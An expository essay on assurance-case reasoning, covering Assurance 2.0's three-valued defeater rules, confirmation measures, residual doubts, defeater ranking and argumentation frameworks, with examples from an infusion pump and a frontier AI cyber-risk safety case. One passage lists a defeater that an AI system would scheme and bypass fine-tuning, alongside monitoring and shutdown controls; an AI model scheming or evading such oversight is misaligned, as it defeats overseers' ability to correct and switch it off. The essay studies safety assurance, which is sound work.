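A doubt that nobody has investigated makes the claim unsupported as well, because an argument with an unresolved doubt cannot be indefeasibly sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* follows the same rule, so the top claim stays unsupported until the developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, one whose risk they judge tolerable. This guards against developers who would prefer not to investigate doubts. It also lets a reviewer block an entire case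 by adding a node that reads "I think there's something missing here".

A reader therefore cannot tell from the status alone whether somebody has confirmed a flaw or only suspects one, and has to look at the defeater. If the defeater is true, the developers must revise the argument. If it is unsupported, somebody must finish investigating it.

The same rules apply to a defeater that attacks another defeater. In a standard philosophical example that Rushby discusses, we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit stealing a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin was in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Rushby treats her story as a defeater that her dementia defeats in turn. Under the 2024 rules, the dementia alone would not be enough. As an exploratory defeater, it only makes the story unsupported, and an unsupported defeater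 still blocks the claim that Tom stole the book. Someone would have to show that the story is false, for example by checking the register of births. Elsewhere in their report, Bloomfield and colleagues say more loosely that a well-supported second-level defeater is enough to refute the first, but under their rules, this is true only if the second-level defeater is exact.

### Why a false subclaim does not make its parent false

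Suppose the claim "the alarm sounds whenever flow stops" supports the parent claim "a stoppage never goes unnoticed". If the alarm claim is false, the parent claim may still be true, because nurses may check the pump every few minutes, or a second monitor may catch whatever the alarm misses.

An ordinary step has this form:

sideclaim and all subclaims → parent claim

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". Inferring that the right side is false because the left side is false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false left side is true whether the right side is true or false, so the step gives us no information about the parent claim. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the parent as unsupported.

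Passing "false" upwards would be legitimate if the subclaims were equivalent to the parent claim, so that the parent could not be true without them. The software cannot detect such cases because it does not interpret the claims. To reach a negative conclusion, an author has to use an exact defeater, which must point directly to a claim or another defeater and state the negation of that target. Once the author marks the defeater as exact, the software ignores any existing argument beneath the target.

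A false claim near the bottom of a case becomes an unsupported one at the next ordinary step up, so a proven defect in the alarm and an unanswered question about it can both appear at the top as "unsupported". Bloomfield and colleagues note that what this result means depends on the wording of the top claim. If the claim is "the system is safe", being unsupported means that more work is needed, but if it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", being unsupported amounts to being false.

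Most decompositions are conjunctive, which means that every subclaim must be true. A conjunction may be needed even when a system has two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough to keep it safe. A disjunctive decomposition would let the developers consider only the case where A works, though they don't know in advance which subsystem will survive. They need to show that the system is safe when only A works, when only B works, and when both work, since the two might interfere with each other.

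Disjunction is more useful in arguments that try to establish something bad. Any one of those three cases going wrong would make the system unsafe. In positive arguments, Bloomfield and colleagues know of only one good use for it, in a reusable template where each real system uses only one of several alternatives.

### Cutting graded evidence into three values

Evidence comes in degrees, so the rules need a way to turn it into a status. If the alarm's test record is on file, the measured claim "the alarm sounded in every recorded test" counts as true unless somebody challenges it with a defeater. The assessor judges the strength of the evidence only at the next step, the inference from the measured claim to the useful one.

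For this, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest confirmation measures, such as one that came out of the wartime codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

Good's measure = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

Here E is the evidence and C is the useful claim. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used in the earlier calculations, so it is positive when the ratio is above 1, zero when it is exactly 1 and negative when it is below 1. Applied to the alarm, with logarithms to base 10, it gives these values:

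| Evidence about the alarm | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure | Status with cut-offs at 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests of the current software | 19 | 1.28 | True |
| Clean tests of an older, similar version | 4 | 0.60 | Unsupported |
| Clean tests of unrelated software | 1 | 0 | Unsupported |
| Clean tests read from an indicator wired backwards | 1/19 | −1.28 | False |

The cut-offs are only illustrative. Bloomfield and colleagues set no number for "strongly positive" and allow assessors to apply the idea informally. They call evidence with a strongly negative measure "counter-evidence".

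Counter-evidence can look like support. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) retells a story about American bombers in the Second World War. Engineers found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselages of returning planes and only 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to support putting extra armour on the fuselage. But the sample included only planes that had survived, so the figures showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. If hits to the fuselage had been the deadliest, the returning planes should have had few of them. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

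Whether evidence counts as strong also depends on the measure used. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a verbal scale on which "neutral" stands for a probability of 0.5 and "confident" for 0.9. Evidence that moves an expert from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, log [P(C|E) / P(C)], a score they call "rather lukewarm". But Keynes's measure cannot exceed 0.30 from a neutral start, even if the expert becomes certain. The same evidence scores 0.95 on Good's measure. An assessor who used one cut-off for both measures could easily give the same evidence two different statuses.

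Like the likelihood ratio, Good's measure doesn't account for how probable the claim was beforehand, so a claim can remain improbable despite strong evidence. If an assessor's confidence starts at 0.01, a ratio of 19 raises it only to about 0.16, yet with a cut-off of 1 the rule marks the claim "true". Assessors should be able to see this problem in the step's written justification, but not in the calculation.

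### The light bulb, through two levels of defeater

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a new light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Its subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, and the sideclaim is that nothing else needs considering. All of these have good support, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer then raises an exploratory defeater against the sideclaim. She suggests that the three cases are insufficient because a part that works now may soon fail. She develops this with a disjunctive decomposition, any branch of which would sustain her defeater: the bulb is OK now but wears out, the switch soon fails, or the wiring soon fails.

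The electrician fits only long-life bulbs, so he attaches the exact defeater "the bulb has a long life" to the claim that the bulb is OK now but wears out. This defeater also rests on a disjunction, because the argument is a template for installations that may use either an LED or an incandescent bulb labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. The evidence shows that this bulb is an LED, so the exact defeater is true and the claim is false.

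Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the claims about them are unsupported. The disjunction therefore has one false subclaim, two unsupported ones and no true one, which leaves the reviewer's defeater unsupported. An unsupported defeater is enough to make the sideclaim unsupported, so the top claim is unsupported too and the light is no longer assured, even though nobody has shown that any part will fail.

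The proposed remedy is to revise the main argument. "OK" should mean that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use, and the argument should have a branch for each half. The developers can then mark the reviewer's defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. Normally they would not build such an elaborate subcase. Once they saw that future failure mattered, they would sustain the defeater with a simple assumption and revise the argument straight away.

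Suppose the electrician refuted the claims about the switch and the wiring as well. Under the rules as written, a disjunctive decomposition can make its parent only true or unsupported. Even with all three subclaims false, the reviewer's defeater would be unsupported rather than false, and the light would still lack assurance. This is logical, since something else might fail, such as the fuse. To clear the light, the electrician would have to raise an exact defeater against the reviewer's defeater, claiming that the three cases are sufficient, and show that each part will last and that nothing else can fail.

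The example also shows that wrongly marking a defeater as exact can lead to a false conclusion. "The bulb has a long life" is not strictly the negation of "the bulb is OK now but wears out", because both are false of a bulb that was dead when it left the factory. Bloomfield and colleagues say the written justification should explain the relation, perhaps by refining the two claims. If it doesn't, proof that a dead bulb has no long life would lead the software to conclude that the bulb works now.

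### The alarm under the same rules

D2, the doubt that the technicians may have tested an older version of the software, is an exploratory defeater that challenges the step from the test record to the alarm claim. The alarm claim becomes unsupported as soon as a reviewer raises D2. It stays unsupported if D2 turns out to be true, and becomes true again only if somebody shows that D2 is false.

The probability and size of the doubt make no difference in this logic. The versions of D2 that left the assessor with a confidence of 0.93, 0.86, 0.80 or 0.50 in the earlier calculations all make the alarm claim unsupported. Even if the update changed only the colours on the display, the reviewer cannot record D2 as a true but minor doubt without making the claim unsupported. She could narrow it to "the tests ran on different alarm code", which somebody could then refute. Or the developers could add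 a sideclaim that the alarm code is the same in both versions and provide evidence for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) discuss a very similar doubt in *Assurance 2.0*, about a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test has passed. The engineers validated the oracle against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed "a little". They conclude that, without further information, the evidence has no value, because it has no bearing on the requirements that changed. That is a severe judgement on the evidence as a whole, since good performance on the unchanged requirements still rules out some of the ways in which the oracle could be unsound. The likelihood ratio should presumably be somewhat above 1, though it may still be far too low to make the claim true.

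The silent stoppage (D1) contradicts the alarm claim, but if the reviewer attaches it as an ordinary exploratory defeater, the claim is marked only unsupported, even after everyone agrees that the alarm stayed silent. For the claim to be marked false, she can add an exact defeater, "the alarm sometimes stays silent when flow stops", and support it with D1.

| How the reviewer records the doubt | What investigation shows | Status of the alarm claim |
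|---|---|---|
| D2 as an exploratory defeater | Nothing yet | Unsupported |
| D2 as an exploratory defeater | The tests ran on the older version | Unsupported |
| D2 as an exploratory defeater | The tests ran on the current version | True |
| D1 as an exploratory defeater | The alarm stayed silent | Unsupported |
| D1 as an exploratory defeater | The alarm did sound | True |
| D1 in support of an exact defeater | The alarm stayed silent | False |
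| D1 in support of an exact defeater | The alarm did sound | Unsupported |

The last row may be surprising. If the report of silence was a mistake, D1 is false, but a false subclaim cannot make the exact defeater false, since the alarm might have stayed silent on some other occasion. Meanwhile, the software disregards the test record beneath the alarm claim, so the claim stays unsupported until somebody removes the exact defeater. An exploratory defeater is therefore safer while the incident is under investigation, and an exact one makes more sense once the facts are clear.

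The reviewer could also treat the ward's incident log as counter-evidence. Suppose that such an entry has a probability of 0.2 if the alarm is defective and, because a nurse may have misheard, 0.002 if it works. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 and Good's measure is −2, which is below a cut-off of −1, so the alarm claim counts as false. If she weighs the log together with the clean test record, and the two are independent, the ratio is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19 and the measure is only −0.72, so the claim is unsupported. The verdict can therefore depend on how she groups the evidence.

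### The rules as a logic program

Bloomfield and colleagues also translate their rules into s(CASP), a logic-programming system, so that a computer can answer questions about an argument. An ordinary step becomes a line like this:

`parent :- subclaim1, subclaim2, sideclaim, -defeater`

The symbol ":-" means "holds if", and the commas mean "and". If no defeater points at the step, the last term is absent.

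The translation needs two kinds of negation. Strict negation, "-p", means that the program can prove p false. Weak negation, "NOT p", means only that it cannot prove p. A claim p is unsupported when NOT p and NOT -p both hold, since the program can then prove neither p nor its negation. An exact defeater needs two lines of strict negation, one to make its target true and another to make it false.

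The minus sign before "defeater" puts the burden of proof on the developers, because the parent claim holds only if the program can prove that the defeater is false. With "NOT defeater" instead, the claim would hold as long as nobody had proved the defeater, so an uninvestigated doubt would have no effect. People often reason in this more lenient way about everyday exceptions. For example, we conclude that a bird can fly unless we have reason to think it is a penguin, without first demanding proof that it isn't.

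*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the same reasoning engine to analyse the meaning of Assurance 2.0 cases. It is less clear how much of the three-valued method the assurance-case software implements. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that their toolset, Clarissa/ASCE, did not yet support refutational reasoning, so it could not assess claims as false. In the expanded version of a paper from September of that year, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a "validity plugin" can evaluate arguments with defeaters by the method the paper describes, which includes all three values. The research toolset may have gained the missing feature in between, though they don't say so explicitly.

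Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, an undated release notice for the commercial editor, lists functions for adding defeaters, documenting the response to them and hiding those already addressed. It does not mention calculating which claims are true, false or unsupported as a result.

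## How qualitative review limits the effect of a doubt

The three-valued rules give a reviewer no way to mark a doubt as small, so only the way people handle a small doubt can keep it from having a large effect. They choose which node the defeater points to, decide how long it stays open, and may accept it instead of removing it.

### From raising a doubt to closing it

When a reviewer raises D2, the doubt about the software version, the alarm claim and every claim above it become unsupported. The claims that the pump never delivers too much of the drug and that it lets no air into the line keep their statuses. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues similarly treat confidence figures as meaningless at the affected nodes until somebody resolves the defeater, but allow them to remain elsewhere.

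The software marks only the claims that the reviewer has connected to the doubt, so limiting the doubt's effect this way depends on the reviewer choosing the right claims. For example, if the same faulty test rig also produced the evidence about air in the line, a doubt about the rig should affect both claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to resolve a defeater. One is to show that it is wrong, for instance by finding a build log which proves that the technicians tested the current version. If the reviewer says the alarm claim is false and the developers attach a counter-defeater saying only that it is not false, they have just restated the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend that a counter-defeater usually dispute something in the reasoning offered for the first defeater.

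A complete refutation can be tedious to write out. Once the developers are satisfied that a defeater fails, they may leave the refuting argument unfinished, explain their reasons in a note and mark the defeater "addressed". The software then treats the defeater as a comment. This saves work, but it lets developers restore a claim without a complete argument against the defeater, so a later reviewer has to read the note.

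If the doubt is correct, the developers have to change the argument or the system. They could address a flaw in the system, such as the silent stoppage (D1), by adding a runtime monitor, a separate component that detects the dangerous condition during operation and masks it. A defeater may also expose an assumption that nobody had noticed. The developers can then state and support it, which is easier to document than other repairs because the existing argument stays the same.

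After most repairs, the old defeater makes little sense to a reader because the argument it attacked is gone. Bloomfield and colleagues still want to keep it, since later reviewers may have the same worry. The developers can add a description of the original problem and its solution, or rewrite the reasoning that confirmed the defeater so that it refutes the defeater instead. If developers and evaluators cannot agree on whether a defeater is correct, each side can build its own argument about it.

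An argument is "open" while any defeater is active or any part is incomplete, and "closed" otherwise. An open argument has no deadline. A defeater stays active until someone addresses it, which may happen within hours or never.

### What developers may accept as a residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to be indefeasible despite a remaining doubt if its developers know about the doubt, have examined it and have consciously decided to accept it. For example, a system may be designed to withstand two faults. Past experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault could still occur. The developers could write down an assumption that there will be no more than two faults, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer that they leave a visible defeater on the relevant step, because this way they acknowledge the concern more openly.

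Whether a doubt may stay depends on its risk, which is the likelihood of the failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences, ideally in the worst case. It also depends on how many similar doubts there are.

| Level | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold for concern | The developers must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | The developers must limit the number; if they succeed, the group is "manageable" and may remain |
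| Negligible | Even many such doubts together are below the threshold | The doubts may remain |

Bloomfield and Rushby say of minor doubts that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". If each doubt used up 2% of the risk that the assessors were willing to tolerate, ten would use up 20% and a hundred would use up 200%.

The main example is static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it. The tool raises an alarm wherever it cannot rule out an error, and people then review the alarms, most of which may be false. Suppose every reviewer was wrong and every dismissed alarm was a real bug. Each bug might appear very rarely, but together they might cause failures far too often. The developers would then need a better theorem prover or a different kind of analysis. By contrast, the same tool's warnings about programming style might be negligible however many there were.

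Some of these risks are much easier to estimate than others. Records of past sensor failures help assessors estimate how often three sensors will fail together, but nobody can say much about the consequences of a bug that a reviewer overlooked. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors need only good grounds for thinking the risk is well below the threshold, not an exact figure. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave experts to judge both the risk and the threshold as best they can.

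They do exclude one kind of doubt altogether. If someone suspects that a step of reasoning is wrong, so that the subclaims do not establish the parent claim, the developers must investigate and eliminate the suspicion. They may sometimes leave a weakly written justification in place if everyone believes the step is right. On this reading, the developers could not accept D2 until somebody had compared the two versions of the software. If the comparison showed that the update had changed only the colours on the display, D2 would be true but harmless, and they could presumably accept it.

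Once assessors accept D2 as a remaining doubt, the software treats it as false. An assessor who gave the older tests a confidence of 0.80 would see the alarm claim change from unsupported to true, the same status it would have if the technicians had tested the current version. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd for assessors to become confident that a system has no critical faults by ignoring remaining doubts that might reveal some. They justify this by arguing that the ignored doubts pose an insignificant risk.

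That justification supports the decision to use the system better than it supports the claim. Developers may accept even a defeater that investigation has shown to be true. Suppose D1 is confirmed, but nurses check the pump so often that a silent stoppage would do little harm, so the experts might reasonably rate the risk as minor. If the developers then accept D1 as a residual doubt, the software will mark "the alarm sounds whenever flow stops" as true, although everyone involved knows of an occasion when it didn't. The developers should reword the claim instead, but whether they do depends on their own care, because the acceptance criteria measure risk rather than truth.

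### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation, which calls claims "goals", has an optional "dialectic extension" for recording challenges. Bloomfield and colleagues compare it with their own method. A challenge is a special kind of arrow that can point to a node or to another arrow. This suits D2, because the reviewer can challenge the "supported by" link between the test record and the alarm goal without challenging the record or the goal. If the challenge succeeds, a large X marks the link as defeated.

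Experts then judge how much of the argument the challenge affects. According to the standard, they will usually restructure the argument at that point, and it is up to them whether the finished case should still show the challenge.

The two methods differ most when a claim has several supports. Suppose the alarm goal rests on the test record and on years of good service in other hospitals. If the link from the tests is crossed out, an expert using Goal Structuring Notation may decide that the service record is sufficient and still accept the goal. In Assurance 2.0, D2 overrides the service record too, and the developers must change the argument or close the doubt to restore the alarm claim. Because the expert is free to judge the remaining support, a small doubt can have a small effect. But two experts could disagree about how much support is enough, and a reader who sees only the X cannot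 tell how much either of them required.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer their own balance between usefulness and rigour. Some software takes a middle course. Carneades, a program that weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, lets users attach weights to premises. Under one of its standards of proof, a conclusion holds if a surviving argument for it outweighs every surviving argument against it. Takai and Kido built on these ideas, and the commercial editor Astah GSN implements their work. Weights stop a trivial doubt from defeating a strong claim. But under that Carneades standard, a counterargument that is narrowly outweighed does not weaken the conclusion at all. This feature led Pollock to abandon his own all-or-nothing rule.

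### When an open doubt cannot be closed

Qualitative review gives an improbable worry and a near-certain flaw the same mark while they are open, and estimates by Barrett and colleagues show how much such doubts can differ in probability. They asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to estimate the probability that investigation would confirm each of eight defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks. They repeated the question over several rounds, giving the model a summary of the previous answers, until the estimates were close together. The model gave 73% to the defeater that attackers' own datasets would undermine the developers' evaluation, and 19% to the defeater that the AI system would scheme and bypass fine-tuning. When they ran the whole procedure ten times, each defeater's estimate varied by only a few percentage points, which shows that the procedure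 is repeatable but not that its estimates are accurate.

Even if we accept the figures, ranking the doubts by probability alone would be unsafe, because a scheming model might do far more harm than a flawed dataset.

The usual reply is that defeaters are temporary prompts for repair. This is convincing for D2 before the hospital buys the pump, because the alarm claim's status hardly matters while somebody checks the version number. It is less convincing if a doubt arises when the pump is already in use on a hundred wards. The hospital must then decide immediately whether to withdraw the pump, and the claim is marked "unsupported" whether the doubt is about a silent alarm or a change of display colours.

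Some doubts may also be impossible to close. The safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied follows a template by Goemans and colleagues. Its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". For conventional cyberattacks, the argument is that the system would not make attackers more capable. Developers can't test a system on kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on noticing them after deployment and switching the system off. One claim in this part of the argument is that detection and shutdown take at most seven days. It has three subclaims:

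- Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- The developers update the safety case within five days of detection.
- They take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

One defeater for the evidence supporting the first subclaim is that novel attacks not involving AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the monitoring would find an attack eventually but perhaps not within a day. To decide whether to accept this as a residual doubt, the developers would have to estimate how likely it is that an attack goes unnoticed for more than a day, and how much damage it would do. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks, and that also makes their risk hard to assess. Barrett and colleagues add that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to specify a method for such assessments.

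They tentatively propose another category, "contextual doubt", for doubts about outside conditions that developers cannot control. They also suggest that developers could rely more on resilience, by arguing that the consequences will be bearable whatever happens. This seems promising, because it might be easier to establish a limit on the damage than to predict an attack. But they do not develop the idea, and such a limit would be hard to establish for a widely available AI system.

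A defender of the strict rules could argue that if nobody can put a limit on the risk, nobody should deploy the system, and the top claim should stay unsupported. This is a reasonable position for the most serious harms. But it means a developer with excellent monitoring gets the same verdict as one with almost none, so the verdict doesn't reflect how much either has reduced the risk. If both deploy their systems anyway, the doubt changes from a temporary prompt for repair into a permanent part of the case, and the method provides little help in judging how much it matters.

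### Choosing which defeater to investigate first

Since one open defeater is enough to leave the top claim unsupported, the developers must eventually deal with all of them. The order in which they do so still affects how much work they waste and how soon they find a serious flaw. If the system is already in use, finding a flaw sooner also gives it less time to do harm. Barrett and colleagues suggest several considerations for choosing the order.

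| Factor | Which defeaters come first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of confirmation | Those most likely to be true | The team finds real flaws sooner |
| Effort | Those that take the least work | The team resolves more of them with the same resources |
| Changes needed if true | Those that would force the largest changes | A large change can invalidate earlier analysis |
| Node attacked | Those that challenge a step of reasoning | They may affect the argument's logical validity |
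| Position in the tree | Those near the top | A repair there can make doubts lower down irrelevant |
| Effect on confidence | Those whose refutation would most raise confidence in the top claim | The overall figure rises faster |
| Scarce resources | Those that need particular experts or equipment, while these are available | The opportunity may not return |

These considerations can conflict, so Barrett and colleagues propose a procedure. The team first takes the defeaters that threaten the argument's logical soundness, and then those that would require the widest changes. It ranks the rest by a score:

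score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that investigation will confirm the defeater. Impact is the increase in confidence in the top claim if investigation refutes the defeater. Effort is a subjective rating between 0 and 1. The team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

Barrett and colleagues apply the score to two defeaters in the seven-day argument. The detection defeater is that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. If it proves true, the developers could reduce the system's ability to carry out such attacks. The shutdown defeater is that decision makers under pressure to keep a system online have failed to follow the shutdown protocol. If that proves true, the developers could give an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision. Barrett and colleagues judge that neither defeater attacks a step of reasoning and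 that neither repair is much harder than the other, so they rely on the score.

The impact of a doubt is calculated by multiplying hypothetical confidence figures, assuming the claims are independent. Each subclaim has one figure for its evidence and one for its sideclaim, and the sideclaim for the step that joins the subclaims has a figure of 0.8.

| Part of the argument | Evidence × sideclaim | Confidence |
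|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update within five days | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Seven-day claim | 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 | 0.17 |

They then suppose that refuting the detection defeater would raise 0.6 to 0.85 and bring the seven-day claim to 0.25. Refuting the shutdown defeater would raise 0.8 to 0.9 and bring the claim to 0.20. The seven-day claim stands in for the top claim in this small example. With all weights set to 1, the scores are as follows.

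| | Detection defeater | Shutdown defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of confirmation | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact of refutation | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 | (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate the detection defeater first. The impacts are slightly too high because Barrett and colleagues subtracted figures they had already rounded. Without the rounding, the impacts are about 0.073 and 0.022 and the scores are 1.37 and 0.84, so the detection defeater still comes first.

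This example is a weak test of the formula because the detection defeater is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort, so it would come first under any positive weights. The effort weight, w₃, can never change the order, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues introduce the weights partly so that a team with few resources can give more importance to effort. Changing w₃ doesn't do this, but raising effort to a power greater than 1 would.

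Adding probability to impact causes another difficulty. Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts in their example are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and they recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. With equal weights, impact hardly affects the score. For example, a third defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.6 and no effect on confidence would score 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the team would investigate it before either of the others. The earlier steps of the procedure would prevent this only if they screened out every trivial doubt.

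The score also treats defeaters as independent, which Barrett and colleagues regard as a serious simplification for AI systems. Confirming one defeater may make another more likely. A single test may settle both, or fixing one may remove the other. Barrett and colleagues propose further work on groups of related defeaters.

Despite these faults, the ranking gives degrees of doubt a use in a qualitative review. A doubt's probability and size can determine when someone examines it, but they don't affect the claim's status while the doubt awaits review.

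### How reviewers record doubts

Reviewers need a list of defeaters before they can rank them, and published cases contain few. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial assurance cases that mentioned no defeaters. They selected six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently, and the team then agreed on seven broad categories.

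One category of defeater is logical fallacies, such as concluding that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Another is contextual defeaters, which concern the conditions of use. For example, the wind may be stronger than expected and drain the battery, or the pilot may miscalculate the length of the flight. A third category concerns the validity of evidence. For example, the tests that set a maximum wind speed may not have included turbulent wind.

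These categories describe where a problem comes from and do not match the distinction between rebutting, undermining and undercutting. D2 and D3 would both seem to fall under the validity of evidence, although one undercuts and the other undermines. The categories also do not indicate how serious a defeater is. Gohar and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a checklist and admit that its categories overlap. It is uncertain whether the taxonomy helps people find more defeaters, since the reviewer of the 600-element infusion pump case did better with a free search than with a list of types.

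The same group (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) later addressed what reviewers should write down about each defeater in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and designed a form to satisfy them. A status field records whether the defeater is open, mitigated or residual. Other fields record the reasons for raising or dismissing it, its severity and potential impact, the limits of any mitigation and the risks that remain. A card can therefore preserve much of the information that the label "unsupported" leaves out.

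One example card concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The challenged claim is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. The defeater is that its sensors sometimes disagree, for instance when the sun is near the horizon, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. In two of eight test flights, evasive manoeuvres came late. The card lists the severity as moderate to high and the status as open. The proposed mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but this is not possible on every airframe, and a risk of missing another aircraft remains. A manager could base a provisional decision on this card, such as grounding the drone at dusk.

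The other detailed example is a circuit made of DNA strands. The card gives the defeater's severity as high and its status as "mitigated", but "mitigated" clearly does not mean refuted here, because the card also lists remaining risks, including temperature sensitivity and timing errors that may build up when circuits are connected. In Assurance 2.0, the developers would have to record these risks as separate defeaters and justify accepting them before closing the case.

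Cards could be particularly useful for accepted doubts, because they have space to list the events that should prompt a fresh look. If the pump's developers accepted a minor doubt about the alarm because nurses check on patients every few minutes, a cut in staffing would be a reason to reopen it. Without a record of that reason, a new safety engineer might never connect the staffing cut to the doubt.

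A team can still fill in a better form dishonestly. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out defeaters, misclassifies them or records only convenient ones to make a case look robust. Accepting a defeater as a residual doubt seems especially open to this, since rating a significant doubt as minor can be enough to close a case. Gohar and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, criteria for completeness and automatic searches of logs and past failures. So far they have published two case studies and a dozen further cards, all of which the designers prepared themselves. They leave user studies to future work, so there is little evidence yet about whether the cards improve decisions.

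### When to stop searching

Reviewers also have to decide when they have searched long enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe indefeasibility as the stopping criterion, but a team can't tell from that criterion alone whether it has reached that state. Diemert, who has used Eliminative Argumentation on real systems, interviewed 19 practitioners for his dissertation and found that there was still no rule for when to stop searching.

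Barrett and colleagues propose searching in rounds. The team that wrote the safety case looks for defeaters first, then experts from elsewhere in the organisation, and finally outsiders such as independent researchers or government agencies. The team revises the case after each round. The rounds provide some evidence about completeness, because if the outsiders find a dozen serious defeaters, the earlier searches were plainly inadequate. But the search ends when there are no more reviewers on the list, and some defeaters may still be undiscovered. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the evaluators' different mindset, since they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

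## What a claim gains when a defeater is refuted

Many of the doubts that reviewers raise turn out to be mistaken. Suppose a reviewer raises D2, the doubt that the technicians tested an older version of the pump's software, and an engineer then finds a build log showing that they tested the current one. Confidence in the alarm claim might return to its level before D2 was raised. It might also end up a little lower, because some suspicion lingers, or higher, because there is one less reason to doubt the claim. Each of these answers is supported by a formal method.

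### Full recovery

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which reduce a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A framework omits what the arguments mean and how strong they are. Dung then asked which arguments someone could reasonably accept together.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the idea with labels. Each argument is in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided:

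- An argument is in if, and only if, every argument that attacks it is out.
- An argument is out if, and only if, at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- Any other argument is undecided.

The dispute about the software version is a chain of three arguments:

- A: The alarm works, because it passed its tests.
- B: The tests ran on an older version, so they do not show that this alarm works.
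- C: The build log shows that the tests ran on the current version.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is labelled "in" (accepted). B is therefore "out" (rejected), and because B was the only argument against A, A is "in". Logicians call this recovery reinstatement. A ends up with the same label it would have had without B.

Now suppose someone objects that the engineer may have picked up the log of a different project. This new argument, D, attacks C. D is in, so C is out, B is in and A is out. Each argument added to the end of the chain reverses the verdict on A, however improbable the new argument is, because the rules accept any argument that nobody has attacked. The verdict may also stay open. If two build logs contradict each other, each attacks the other, and the rules allow both to be undecided, which leaves B and A undecided as well.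 (They also allow either log to win, and Dung defined several kinds of solution, some more cautious than others.)

Bloomfield and Rushby found no direct use for Dung's frameworks, because they want developers to remove the conflicts in a case rather than draw conclusions while the conflicts remain. In Dung's framework, if B attacks a claim and C attacks B, C defeats B and fully restores the claim as long as nobody has attacked C. Assurance 2.0 also restores the claim fully, but only if someone shows that B is false.

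Under both sets of rules, a claim with three defeaters gains nothing until the developers have refuted all three. But according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, refuting defeaters quickly can raise the numerical confidence in a top claim that remains logically unsupported.

### Partial recovery

Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed a gradual rule, which gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of a label:

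strength = 1 / (1 + sum of the attackers' strengths)

Nothing attacks C, so its strength is 1. B has one attacker of strength 1, so its strength is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A's strength is then 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667. The build log has raised A's strength from 0.5, its value when nothing attacked B, but has not restored it to 1.

| Arguments in the chain | Dung's label for A | Gradual strength of A |
|---|---|---|
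| A alone | In | 1 |
| A, B | Out | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | In | 0.667 |
| A, B, C, D | Out | 0.6 |
| A, B, C, D and an attack on D | In | 0.625 |

As the chain grows, A's strength settles at about 0.618, the positive solution of x = 1/(1 + x). More remote objections therefore matter less and less, which seems more sensible than letting each one reverse the verdict. Adding separate arguments against B also strengthens A. With nine, B falls to 0.1 and A rises to 0.909, but no finite number will bring A back to 1.

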